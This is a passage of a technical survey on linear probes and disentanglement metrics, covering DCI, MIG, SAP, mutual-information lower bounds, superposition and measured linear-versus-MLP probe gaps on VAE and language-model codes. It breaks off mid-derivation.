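# Linear probes and the information that latent codes carry about generative factors

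## Codes, generative factors and the probes used to compare them

In machine learning, a representation is a mapping that turns raw data, such as an image, into a shorter list of numbers. Researchers call that list a latent code, or code, and want it to keep what matters about the image in a form that other programs can use. To find out what a code contains, they usually train a second, small model on it, called a probe, and check how well the probe recovers facts about the image that they already know. The probe is very often linear, which means it multiplies each number in the code by a weight and outputs the sum of the results plus a constant. To predict a category such as "heart" or "square", it then applies a threshold or a softmax (a function that turns scores into probabilities). Linear probes take little compute to fit and are easy to inspect, but a low score may mean either that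 the code lacks the information or that it holds the information in a nonlinear form that no weighted sum can recover.

A program that draws a small picture of a white heart on a black background needs a size, a position and an angle of rotation. These are the generative factors, written $z = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$, and the program is a function $g$ that turns them into an image, $x = g(z)$. An encoder $r$, usually trained without access to the factors, maps the image to a code $c = r(x)$ with $L$ dimensions. The researcher then freezes the encoder and trains a probe $f$ to predict the factors from the code, $\hat{z} = f(c)$. Because the true size, position and rotation of every heart are recorded, the researcher can compare $\hat{z}$ with $z$ directly.

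### Data sets and encoders

The heart comes from dSprites, the most common test set in this literature. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) describes the set as 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, one for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Shapes3D has 480,000 colour images of a solid object in a room, and varies the object's shape, size and orientation along with the colours of the floor, wall and object. Cars3D shows car models from different angles. MPI3D shows a robotic arm, and its real-world version consists of camera images with seven known factors. The factors in all of these sets are few, discrete and independent of one another, which makes the sets somewhat artificial but allows $z$ to be known exactly.

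Most of the encoders come from variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which one neural network, the encoder, compresses an image and another, the decoder, rebuilds it. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each code dimension, and the decoder works from a random draw from that distribution. The training objective penalises distributions that differ from a standard normal one. The β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a number β greater than 1, in the hope that a more constrained code will give each factor its own dimension. After training, researchers normally use the means as the code instead of random draws. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained more than 14,000 models of this family, all with ten-dimensional codes, and released their scoring software as the library disentanglement_lib.

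### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

A perfect code for the heart would consist of the generative factors themselves, possibly reordered and rescaled, according to *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018). If the code has more dimensions than there are factors, the extra ones should be dead, meaning that they don't help predict any factor. The framework measures how far a real code falls short of this with three scores, all computed from the same set of probes.

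The researcher trains one probe per factor and measures how much each probe relies on each code dimension. These measurements form a factor-code matrix $R$ with $L$ rows and $K$ columns, where $R_{ij} \geq 0$ is the importance of dimension $c_i$ for predicting factor $z_j$.

Disentanglement (D) concerns the rows. Dividing a row by its sum gives a probability distribution over factors, $P_{ij} = R_{ij} / \sum_k R_{ik}$, and the score of dimension $c_i$ is one minus the entropy of that distribution:

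$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{ik} \log_K P_{ik}$$

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and using a base-$K$ logarithm scales it from 0 to 1. A dimension that matters for only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all factors scores 0. The overall score is a weighted average, $D = \sum_i \rho_i D_i$, with weights $\rho_i = \sum_j R_{ij} / \sum_{ij} R_{ij}$, so dead dimensions hardly count.

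Completeness (C) applies the same idea to the columns. With $\tilde{P}_{ij} = R_{ij} / \sum_l R_{lj}$, the score of factor $z_j$ is

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \tilde{P}_{lj} \log_L \tilde{P}_{lj}$$

and C is the plain average over factors. It equals 1 when each factor depends on only one code dimension.

Informativeness (I) is about the quality of the predictions themselves. Eastwood and Williams reported the prediction error as it stood, so that lower was better. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, turned it round, which puts the best value of all three scores at 1:

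$$I_j = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\ell(z_j, f_j(c))]$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss function, such as a suitably scaled error, and I is the average over factors.

To illustrate the difference between D and C, suppose an encoder stores the heart's size in $c_1$, its horizontal position in $c_2$, and the sine and cosine of its rotation in $c_3$ and $c_4$. Suppose also that the probe for rotation relies equally on $c_3$ and $c_4$.

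| | Size | Position | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $c_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $c_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $c_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row has a single nonzero entry, so D = 1. Rotation is encoded in two of the four dimensions, so its completeness is $1 - \log_4 2 = 0.5$, and C is about 0.83. If the encoder instead stores size and position together in $c_1$, for example as 32 times the size index plus the position index, and leaves $c_2$ unused, a flexible probe can still recover both factors. C stays at 0.83 because each of these factors still depends on one dimension, but D drops to about 0.58.

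The sine and cosine may not deserve the lower score, because they place an angle of 359 degrees next to an angle of 1 degree, while a single number running from 0 to 360 places them far apart. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, use this case to argue that completeness, which they call compactness, should not be part of the definition of a disentangled code.

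The matrix $R$ depends on the probe as well as on the code. Eastwood and Williams used two probes, a lasso and a random forest. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero; after standardising all variables, they took the absolute weight $|W_{ij}|$ as the importance. The random forest averaged ten decision trees, and the importance of a dimension was the share of splits the trees made on it. Their test images showed a teapot with five factors (two viewing angles and three colour values), and every code had ten dimensions. The D of a plain principal components analysis was 0.29 under the lasso and 0.50 under the random forest. The D of a β-VAE rose from 0.66 to 0.90, which put it ahead of an ordinary VAE that had scored slightly higher under the lasso. The codes were the same under both probes, so D should be reported with the probe used, even though it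 is meant to describe the layout of the code.

### Mutual information

There is a way to define the information in a code without choosing a probe. The entropy $H(z)$ of a factor is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the code, and $H(z \mid c)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(c; z) = H(z) - H(z \mid c)$$

If the rotation takes 40 equally likely values, evenly spaced around the circle, its entropy is $\log_2 40$, or about 5.32 bits. A code that reveals the angle only up to a half turn leaves two equally likely candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries about 4.32 bits about the rotation. The mutual information between a code and a discrete factor $z$ lies between 0, when they are independent, and the factor's entropy $H(z)$, when the code determines the factor. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*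 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) divides by this maximum to make factors with different numbers of values comparable.

The mutual information between a code and a generative factor stays the same under any invertible transformation of the code, such as stretching it, bending it or scrambling it with a reversible cipher. Prediction error can change, because a given probe may predict the factor well from the original code but fail on the scrambled one.

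The two quantities are still related. Let a probe output a probability $q(z \mid c)$ for each value of the factor, and measure its error by the log loss, $-\log_2 q(z \mid c)$. The average log loss can never fall below $H(z \mid c)$, so

$$H(z) - \text{average log loss} \leq I(c; z)$$

and the gap is the average distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. On a large enough test set, then, a probe that succeeds establishes that at least so much information is there. A probe that fails establishes no upper limit, unless there is some independent reason to think the probe was good enough. Accuracy and squared error do not convert into bits this neatly, though the same asymmetry holds for them.

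Mutual information is hard to estimate. A simple method sorts the values of each code dimension into bins and counts how often each bin occurs with each factor value. With 20 bins per dimension, a ten-dimensional code has about ten trillion cells, far too many to fill. Researchers therefore apply the method to one dimension at a time, which misses information that the dimensions carry only in combination. Suppose $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a two-valued factor is 1 exactly when they differ. Each dimension alone carries zero bits about the factor, so a table of single-dimension mutual informations would make the code look uninformative, even though the pair carries one full bit. Binning also limits how much information the method can detect in a single dimension. 20 bins can convey at most 4.32 bits, less than the 5 bits needed to identify one of 32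 positions.

### Two meanings of "informativeness"

The literature has used the word "informativeness" both for everything the code contains and for the part that a linear model can reach.

Eastwood and Williams intended the first meaning. They define informativeness as the amount of information that a representation captures about the factors, and treat prediction error as a way to measure it. They recognized that this measurement depends on the probe's capacity, or how complex a function it can fit. They wrote that linear regressors can extract only information that is "explicitly represented", so they considered the random forest's error the better measure. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) takes its definition of informativeness from information theory and includes it as one of three properties of a disentangled representation. Eastwood and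 colleagues keep the same meaning when they require a probe with enough capacity to extract all of the information about a factor.

Locatello and colleagues use the second meaning. They summarise the 2018 framework's informativeness as how accessible the information about the factors is "with linear models". This is narrower than the framework's own definition and close to what Ridgeway and Mozer call explicitness. To compute explicitness, one fits a separate logistic regression (a linear probe for categories) to the whole code for each value $k$ of each factor $j$, to distinguish that value from all the others. The score is the mean area under the ROC curve (AUC) over $j$ and $k$. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example of the value above a random example of anything else, which is 0.5 for guessing.

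Ridgeway and Mozer explain why they considered mutual information insufficient. They compare two codes that each carry exactly 1 bit about a two-valued factor. A straight line separates the two values in one code but not in the other. They call the first code more explicit because reading the factor from it takes less computation. They concede that what counts as little computation depends on what processes the code next, and that a Gaussian classifier could easily read some codes that a single linear boundary cannot separate. They defend the linear standard on the grounds that codes often feed into further neural networks, whose units begin by computing a weighted sum of their inputs.

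A linear probe's accuracy is a reasonable thing to measure, but it can rank codes in the opposite order from total information. Under a linear probe, a noisy copy of the heart's rotation, stored as a plain number, may score higher than an exact but scrambled copy, but it will score lower under a probe that can undo the scrambling. Whether one representation is "more informative" than another can therefore depend on which quantity is meant. Eastwood and colleagues respond by using "informativeness" only for total information and "explicitness" for a separate score based on the probe capacity needed. The same ambiguity lies behind Locatello and colleagues' concern that the correlation between disentanglement scores and downstream performance (accuracy on a later task solved from the code) may be an artefact of the linear models used to compute some of the scores.

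### Which score uses which estimator

Not all of the scores do rest on linear models, and several rest on different models in their original form and in disentanglement_lib.

| Score | What the estimator predicts or measures | Original estimator | Estimator in disentanglement_lib |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | Which factor was held fixed, from differences between codes | Linear classifier | Logistic regression |
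| FactorVAE score | Which factor was held fixed, from the least variable dimension | Majority vote | Majority vote |
| SAP | A factor's value, from one dimension | Linear regression, or thresholds for categories | Linear support vector machine |
| DCI (D, C and I) | A factor's value, from the whole code | Lasso or random forest | Gradient boosted trees |
| Explicitness | A factor's value, from the whole code | One-versus-rest logistic regression | Left out of the 2020 study |
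| MIG | Mutual information of one dimension and one factor | Estimate from the encoder's full distribution | 20 bins on the mean code |
| Modularity | Mutual information of one dimension and one factor | 20 bins | 20 bins |

The BetaVAE score, which Higgins and colleagues introduced with the β-VAE, uses a linear classifier to predict which generative factor the two pictures in a pair share. To test size, for example, the researcher generates pairs that match in size and differ at random in everything else. The classifier's input is the absolute difference between the two codes, averaged over pairs. In a disentangled code, the dimension for size shows a difference of zero, and the classifier learns to associate that zero with size. Kim and Mnih showed that a code can get a perfect score while containing nothing about one of the factors. If every other factor has its own dimension, the classifier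 can identify the missing one by the absence of any zero. In their example, a β-VAE captured horizontal position, vertical position and scale but not rotation, and scored 100% (with shape left out of the test). Their FactorVAE score instead rescales the dimensions, finds the one that varies least, and predicts the fixed factor from its index by majority vote.

The remaining scores, explicitness aside, build a factor-code matrix and then summarise it. SAP, short for Separated Attribute Predictability, is due to Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*. Each entry of their matrix is the $R^2$ of a straight line fitted from one dimension to one factor, meaning the share of the factor's variance that the line explains. For each factor they subtract the second-highest entry from the highest, and they average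 the differences. The mutual information gap, or MIG, of Chen and colleagues does the same with normalised mutual information:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{I(c_{(1)}; z_j) - I(c_{(2)}; z_j)}{H(z_j)}$$

where $c_{(1)}$ and $c_{(2)}$ are the two dimensions with the most information about $z_j$. Both scores compare dimensions within a factor, and so they measure completeness more than disentanglement, a classification on which *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) and Locatello and colleagues agree. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity compares factors within a dimension. If $m_{if}$ is the mutual information between dimension $i$ and factor $f$, $\theta_i$ is the largest such value for that dimension and $N$ is the number of factors, then the dimension scores

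$$1 - \frac{\sum_{f \neq f^*} m_{if}^2}{\theta_i^2 (N-1)}$$

where $f^*$ is the factor that attains the maximum. Modularity is the mean over dimensions. It says nothing about whether every factor appears somewhere in the code, which is why Ridgeway and Mozer report explicitness alongside it.

Some of the library's seemingly minor departures from the originals may matter a good deal. Chen and colleagues computed MIG from the encoder's full distribution, including its noise, while Locatello and colleagues use only the means, arguing that people use the means as the code in practice. Both versions are still used. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports MIG for the means and for sampled codes, and finds it lower for the sampled codes because of the noise.

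Locatello and colleagues also treat every factor as a set of categories and replace regression with classification throughout. They point out that regression makes no sense for a factor like shape. It does make sense for position, and using classification there changes what "linear" means. If a code has a single dimension that equals the heart's horizontal position exactly, from 1 to 32, a straight line fits it perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1. A one-versus-rest logistic regression, however, has to separate position 16 from all the others with a score that only rises or only falls along that dimension. It can do hardly better than chance, since about half of the other positions lie on each side. Averaged over all 32 positions, the best AUC such a probe can reach is about 0.76. Two linear probes can therefore give the same code a perfect score and a mediocre one when the factor has many ordered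 values. Ridgeway and Mozer largely avoided this problem in their own tests by reducing camera elevation and azimuth to two values each.

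## How a linear probe understates the information in a code

### Why a probe's score is a lower bound

The lower bound that a probe's log loss sets on mutual information has a short derivation, which shows where the missing part goes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give it for language models, but it holds for any code. Write $p(z \mid c)$ for the true distribution of the factor given the code and $q(z \mid c)$ for the probe's prediction. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm splits the remaining uncertainty into two terms:

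$$H(z \mid c) = -\mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(z \mid c)] = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(z \mid c)]}_{\text{cross-entropy}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid c)\big)\right]}_{\text{error of the probe}}$$

The cross-entropy is the probe's expected log loss, so $H(z)$ minus the cross-entropy is less than $I(c; z)$ by exactly the probe's error. A linear probe can only output distributions of one form, a softmax of weighted sums. If the true distribution has a different form, the error stays above zero however much data the probe trains on. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) points out that the conditional entropy itself doesn't directly depend on how complex the relation between code and factor is.

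Researchers estimate the cross-entropy from the probe's average log loss on held-out data. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) then divides the lower bound on mutual information by the factor's entropy, $H(z)$, to get a percentage. If the heart's rotation has an entropy of 5.32 bits and a probe's held-out log loss is 3.32 bits, the code carries at least 2 bits about the rotation, or 38% of the total, and may carry all 5.32. A log loss above 5.32 bits gives a negative bound, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

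For the same reason, a linear probe can rank two codes in the wrong order. The difference between the codes' scores equals the true difference in information minus the difference between the two probes' errors, which are unknown. Pimentel and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared a representation with a simplified version of itself. The simplified version can't contain more information than the original, but its estimate can still be higher.

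Comparisons between the layers of one network have the same problem. Processing a signal can't add information about its source (the data-processing inequality), so if each layer depends only on the one before it, the information about a factor can't increase with depth. But *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) describes linear estimates that fall short of the true value and often peak in the middle layers, and attributes the shortfall to limited probe capacity. When the score rises from one layer to the next in such a network, the information must have become easier for the probe to read.

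### The best possible linear fit

For a numerical factor and squared error, one can calculate the best linear score without training anything. Let $\Sigma_{cc}$ be the covariance matrix of the code's dimensions and $\Sigma_{cz}$ the vector of covariances between each dimension and the factor. The highest $R^2$ that any weighted sum plus a constant can reach is

$$R^2_{\text{lin}} = \frac{\Sigma_{cz}^\top \, \Sigma_{cc}^{-1} \, \Sigma_{cz}}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

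With a single code dimension this is just the squared correlation, $\mathrm{Cov}(c,z)^2 / (\mathrm{Var}(c)\,\mathrm{Var}(z))$. The best that a probe of any kind can do is to predict the average value of the factor for each code, which gives

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[z \mid c])}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

The two scores are equal when $\mathbb{E}[z \mid c]$ is a weighted sum of the code's dimensions plus a constant. Otherwise, the linear score is lower. The linear score depends only on variances and covariances, so a linear probe misses any dependence between $z$ and the code that leaves $z$'s covariances with the code's dimensions at zero.

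If code and factor are jointly Gaussian, the linear probe captures all the information the code carries about the factor. The conditional mean is then linear, and the score converts into bits through $I(c;z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - R^2_{\text{lin}})$, so an $R^2$ of 0.75 corresponds to 1 bit. Real codes for sets like dSprites aren't jointly Gaussian with the factors, because the factors take evenly spread values, while the VAE objective pulls the codes towards a normal distribution. Suppose an encoder gives horizontal position its own dimension, keeps the positions in order, and stretches their uniform distribution into an exactly normal one. Then $R^2_{\text{lin}} = 3/\pi$, or about 0.955. This understates the information, but few people would draw a wrong conclusion from it. The understatement can be much larger, as the next four codes show.

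### Four codes that linear probes misjudge

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* gives a counterexample to the SAP score, which is built from the $R^2$ of straight-line fits. Two factors are uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and the code stores the 15th power of each: $c_1 = z_1^{15}$ and $c_2 = z_2^{15}$. Taking the 15th root recovers each factor, so the code loses no information. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, define an informative representation as one that maps different factor values to different codes, or equivalently one that some function, not necessarily linear, can undo. This code is fully informative by that definition, and it is also perfectly disentangled and complete.

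The linear score follows from the moments of the uniform distribution. The covariance is $\mathbb{E}[z^{16}] = 1/17$, the variance of the factor is $1/3$ and the variance of the code is $\mathbb{E}[z^{30}] = 1/31$, so

$$R^2 = \frac{(1/17)^2}{(1/3)(1/31)} = \frac{93}{289} \approx 0.32$$

Each factor is independent of the other dimension, so the second-highest entry that SAP subtracts is zero. The SAP score should therefore also be about 0.32, and the paper reports 0.32 from 10,000 samples.

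The line fits poorly because the 15th power flattens most of the range. A factor value of 0.8 becomes a code value of 0.035, so 80% of the data has codes within 0.035 of zero. The fitted line has a slope of 31/17, so it predicts 0.06 for a true value of 0.8 and 1.82 for a true value of 1. For a general odd power $p$, the score is $3(2p+1)/(p+2)^2$. The score is still 0.84 for a cube, but it approaches zero as $p$ grows, even though the code stays invertible.

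In theory, this does not affect mutual information, and in the paper MIG accordingly passes the test that SAP fails. But mutual information is usually estimated by binning the samples. With 20 bins of equal width between −1 and 1, the two middle bins would contain 86% of the samples, so the estimate would also lose much of the information.

A linear estimator can also make a score too high. In a second example from the same paper, the code has three dimensions: $c_1 = z_1$, $c_2 = z_1^{25} + z_2^{25}$ and $c_3 = z_2$. A disentangled code shouldn't mix the factors as $c_2$ does, but a linear fit detects little of this mixing. The paper reports a SAP score of 0.98. The covariance formula gives about 0.90, because $c_2$ still explains a tenth of each factor's variance, but this is still too high.

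**An angle.** Store the heart's rotation $\theta$, uniform around the circle, as the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The pair determines the angle completely. If the probe has to predict the raw angle, running from 0 to $2\pi$, then the cosine has zero covariance with it, the sine has a covariance of −1, and the result is

$$R^2 = \frac{(-1)^2}{(1/2)(\pi^2/3)} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61$$

The best linear prediction is $\hat\theta = \pi - 2\sin\theta$. It is right at 180 degrees and worst near 0 and 360 degrees, where it also predicts 180. If the researcher instead records the factor as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, a linear probe predicts both targets perfectly and $R^2$ is 1. The code is the same in both cases, so the missing 39% of the variance comes from cutting the circle open to write the angle as a single number. Moving the cut to another angle moves the large errors there and leaves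 the score at 0.61. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that a fully linear encoding of variables such as an object's pose may be impossible in neural networks generally, because these variables don't have the topology of a straight line.

Recoding the target doesn't always help. Suppose the code is $(\cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$, which gives the angle only up to a half turn and so carries 4.32 of the 5.32 bits. The two angles that match a given code are half a turn apart, so their cosines average to zero, and so do their sines. Even the most flexible probe trained with squared error on the recoded target therefore gets an $R^2$ of 0. On the raw angle, a linear probe gets about 0.15 and the best possible probe gets 0.25. These low scores come from the loss function as well as the probe, because the best prediction under squared error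 is the average of the possible values. A probe that output probabilities could express "either 30 or 210 degrees".

**Exclusive-or.** Take again the factor that is 1 exactly when two independent coin flips $c_1$ and $c_2$, each 0 or 1, differ. A linear probe sees both dimensions at once and still fails, because the factor has zero covariance with each of them. The best linear prediction is the constant 0.5, with an $R^2$ of 0, although the code carries one full bit. Logistic regression does no better. Its optimum sets both weights to zero, its log loss is 1 bit, and the lower bound is therefore 0 bits. (A well-placed straight boundary would classify three of the four combinations correctly, but minimising the log loss doesn't lead there.)

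The factor can be written as $z = c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2$. If the encoder appended the product $c_1c_2$ to the code as a third dimension, the linear $R^2$ would rise from 0 to 1, even though the product adds no information because it is a function of the other two dimensions. Wide codes have more room for such redundant dimensions, which is one reason to expect linear probes to do better on the large hidden layers of language models than on a ten-dimensional VAE code.

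If three equally common categories lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a single code dimension, one-versus-rest logistic regression has the same problem as with the heart's 32 positions. The two outer categories get an AUC of 1, but the middle one gets 0.5 whatever the weight. The average is 0.83, even though the code identifies the category exactly.

A multinomial model is also linear, but it lets the categories compete. Give category $k$ the score

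$$s_k = t\left(kc - \tfrac{k^2}{2}\right)$$

with some large $t$. Each score is a straight line in $c$, and the highest one always belongs to the category nearest to $c$. At $c = 2$ the three scores are $1.5t$, $2t$ and $1.5t$, so the middle category wins. As $t$ grows, the softmax probabilities approach certainty and the lower bound approaches the full $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The same formula separates all 32 horizontal positions in dSprites. So when a paper reports a "linear probe" on a factor with ordered categories, it matters which of the two models its software fitted.

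### More factors than dimensions

In the four examples, the encoder bends or combines the factors. A linear probe can also fail on a code that is a weighted sum of its factors, if there are more factors than dimensions. This is called superposition, which Klindt and colleagues define as a linear map from factors to code in which some factors have directions that aren't at right angles to each other. Such overlap is unavoidable when there are more factors than dimensions. Superposition is hardly a concern for dSprites, where a ten-dimensional code has enough dimensions for every factor. It matters for language models, because their activations (the numbers in a hidden layer, which serve as the code) plausibly represent far more concepts than a layer has dimensions.

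When there are more factors than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of factor values lead to the same code. The values can still be recovered if the factors are sparse, meaning that only a few are nonzero at once. *From superposition to sparse codes* gives the standard condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most $K$ of $N$ factors are nonzero, a code with on the order of $K\log(N/K)$ dimensions is enough to recover them all with high probability.

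A linear probe may still fail when the code determines every factor. Suppose three directions $a_1, a_2, a_3$ lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the code is $c = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + z_3a_3$, where each factor lies between 0 and 1 and at most two are active. Every point of the plane lies between two of the directions and can be built from those two in only one way, so the code determines all three factors. Suppose a linear probe is then trained to predict whether $z_1$ exceeds 0.5. The correct boundary starts at $0.5a_1$ and runs parallel to $a_2$ when the first two factors are active, and parallel to $a_3$ when the first and third are active. This boundary bends at $0.5a_1$, but the probe's boundary is a straight line, so it can follow only one of the two arms.

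If the training data contain the combinations (1, 2) and (2, 3) but never (1, 3), the probe will follow the first arm and make no mistakes on those data. On (1, 3), it predicts yes only when $z_1 - z_3 > 0.5$. With uniformly distributed factors, it then misses three quarters of the true cases, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 62.5%, compared with 50% for always predicting no. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows this failure in the same setting of three factors in two dimensions. It also shows that a linear probe for the second factor fits poorly from the start, because that factor occurs in both training combinations and the bend is therefore already in the training data.

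Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out what this costs in general. They separate linear representation, where the code is a weighted sum of the factors, from linear accessibility, where a weighted sum of the code returns each factor. If a probe for factor $i$ uses the weights $b_i$, its output is

$$b_i \cdot c = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

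The first term is the signal and the sum is interference from other factors. To keep the error below $\epsilon$ with $k$ factors active, each interfering term should be no larger than about $\epsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ has to grow with $k^2$. Garg and colleagues prove that no cleverer choice of directions avoids this by much:

| Way of decoding | Dimensions needed for $m$ factors, $k$ active |
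|---|---|
| Nonlinear (known from compressed sensing) | on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ is enough |
| Linear, upper bound | on the order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough |
| Linear, lower bound | at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ |

The nonlinear method in the first row selects the factor vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that could have produced the code. The lower bound also covers yes-or-no factors and linear classifiers, so it still applies if the probe has a threshold.

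Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at a time, and find that nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000. A typical language model's hidden size, 4,096, lies between the two. Both figures leave out constant factors that could change them considerably. In their simulations, nonlinear recovery began to work at about twice the number of dimensions the formula gives, and twice 920 is still below 4,096. The linear bound is also a worst-case result, because it requires a small error for every combination of active factors, including those where all the interference adds up. On typical inputs much of the interference cancels, so a linear probe may do better on average than the 20,000 figure suggests.

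They then measured the effect on synthetic data with between 50 and 10,000 factors, testing on combinations withheld from training. Their nonlinear decoder uses an iterative algorithm called FISTA to find, for each code separately, a sparse set of factor values that reproduces it, and then fits logistic regression to those values. Given the true directions $a_j$, it classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size. In practice the directions are unknown, so the decoder has to learn them from the codes. With up to 500 factors, the decoder with learned directions beat a linear probe on the raw code, 0.92 to 0.83. With thousands of factors, the learned directions were mostly wrong and the linear probe did better. The result with the true directions shows that the codes still contained the information, but neither practical method could extract it. Sparse autoencoders, which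 replace the iterative search with a single pass through a trained encoder, had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

Sometimes a linear probe fails on a code in superposition because the information is missing from the code. Klindt and colleagues note that a purely additive code represents "a blue triangle and a red square" by the same sum as a red triangle and a blue square. Because the sums are identical, no probe can distinguish the two scenes.

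### Gaps measured on real codes

The examples show that a linear probe can miss anywhere from none to all of the information in a code. The direct way to measure this gap for trained encoders is to fit a linear and a nonlinear probe to the same frozen codes. The nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. Its score is also a lower bound on the information in the code, so the linear probe misses at least as much as the measured gap. However, a flexible probe may compute an answer that the code doesn't represent in any simple form.

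The largest gaps among recent studies come from chemistry. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, trained a VAE with a 256-dimensional code on about 794,000 molecules written as text strings. They then froze it and predicted 15 computed properties of each molecule from the code. The scores are $R^2$ on held-out molecules:

| Property | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|
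| Number of heavy atoms | 0.975 | 0.996 |
| Number of rotatable bonds | 0.691 | 0.909 |
| Number of hydrogen-bond donors | 0.500 | 0.792 |
| Drug-likeness score (QED) | 0.462 | 0.803 |
| Number of bridgehead atoms | 0.152 | 0.785 |
| Number of spiro atoms | 0.088 | 0.628 |
| Mean of all 15 | 0.703 | 0.895 |

Bridgehead and spiro atoms are places where rings in the molecule join. The code contains information about them, but the linear probe recovers almost none of it. The linear probe also distorts the comparison between properties. It scores 0.500 for hydrogen-bond donors and 0.152 for bridgehead atoms, but under the MLP the two are level. Elabid and colleagues conclude that the code stores such properties in nonlinear combinations of its dimensions.

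Some of the linear score came from predicting properties through string length and similar statistics. The number of heavy atoms, for instance, rises almost in step with the length of the text string, which the code also represents strongly. When the researchers removed the part of each property that these statistics could predict, the mean linear score fell to 0.567 and the MLP's only to 0.859, which widened the gap from 0.19 to 0.29.

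Switching from linear probes to MLPs changed the scores but not the ranking of the encoders. A simpler VAE scored 0.607 with linear probes and 0.831 with MLPs. The main model's lead over it shrank from 0.096 to 0.064, but the main model stayed ahead on all 15 properties. The linear probes had understated the information in both codes, and somewhat more in the weaker one. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses linear probes only to choose between encoders, though a comparison of two similarly trained encoders is weak evidence.

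Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, also found that their conclusions held with MLP probes. They gave language models a text describing a series of turns in a room and probed the hidden layers for the viewer's final direction, which is the sum of the turns, wrapped at 360 degrees. Wrapped sums are closely related to exclusive-or, so linear probes may struggle with them. MLP probes did raise the accuracy, by an amount that the paper doesn't give, but on this task in particular an MLP could be adding up the turns itself. With MLP probes, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B still beat the text-only LLaMA2-7B, and its accuracy still rose up to layer 20 and fell afterwards. The rise is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the probe reads the activations at a single word position, which can gain information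 from other positions as the text passes through the layers.

A linear probe sometimes captures all the information a code carries about a factor. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed Llama-3.2-3B for the spatial relation in sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes reached an accuracy of 1.00 at all three reported layers, and nonlinear probes reached 1.00, 1.00 and 0.97. When a linear probe makes no errors, the code determines the factor, and the probe's lower bound on the information is exact. The task was easy, since each sentence states the relation and all sentences follow one template. A nonlinear probe can represent nearly any linear rule, so the lower score of 0.97 must come from training, and a more flexible probe doesn't guarantee a tighter bound.

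The gaps measured so far in language models are tiny, although superposition predicts a gap on richer tasks. Barin-Pacela and colleagues applied their sparse decoder to eight text-classification data sets. On the activations of Pythia-70M, it averaged 92.38% accuracy, against 92.21% for a linear probe. On those of Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 95.79% against 95.62%, and the linear probe did better on two of the eight sets. All of these tests used the same kinds of text for training and testing, whereas the theory predicts that linear probes fail most on new combinations of concepts. No public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations from training, so the size of the gap on new combinations is still unknown.

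## What a high linear score shows and what it does not

### Recovery up to a linear map

The best argument for linear probes comes from the case where one succeeds completely. Suppose a linear probe predicts every factor without error, so that $z = Wc + b$ for some matrix $W$ and constant vector $b$. Suppose also that the code has as many dimensions as there are factors ($L = K$), and that no factor is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. Then $W$ must be invertible, because otherwise some weighted sum of the factors would never vary. Solving for the code gives

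$$c = W^{-1}(z - b)$$

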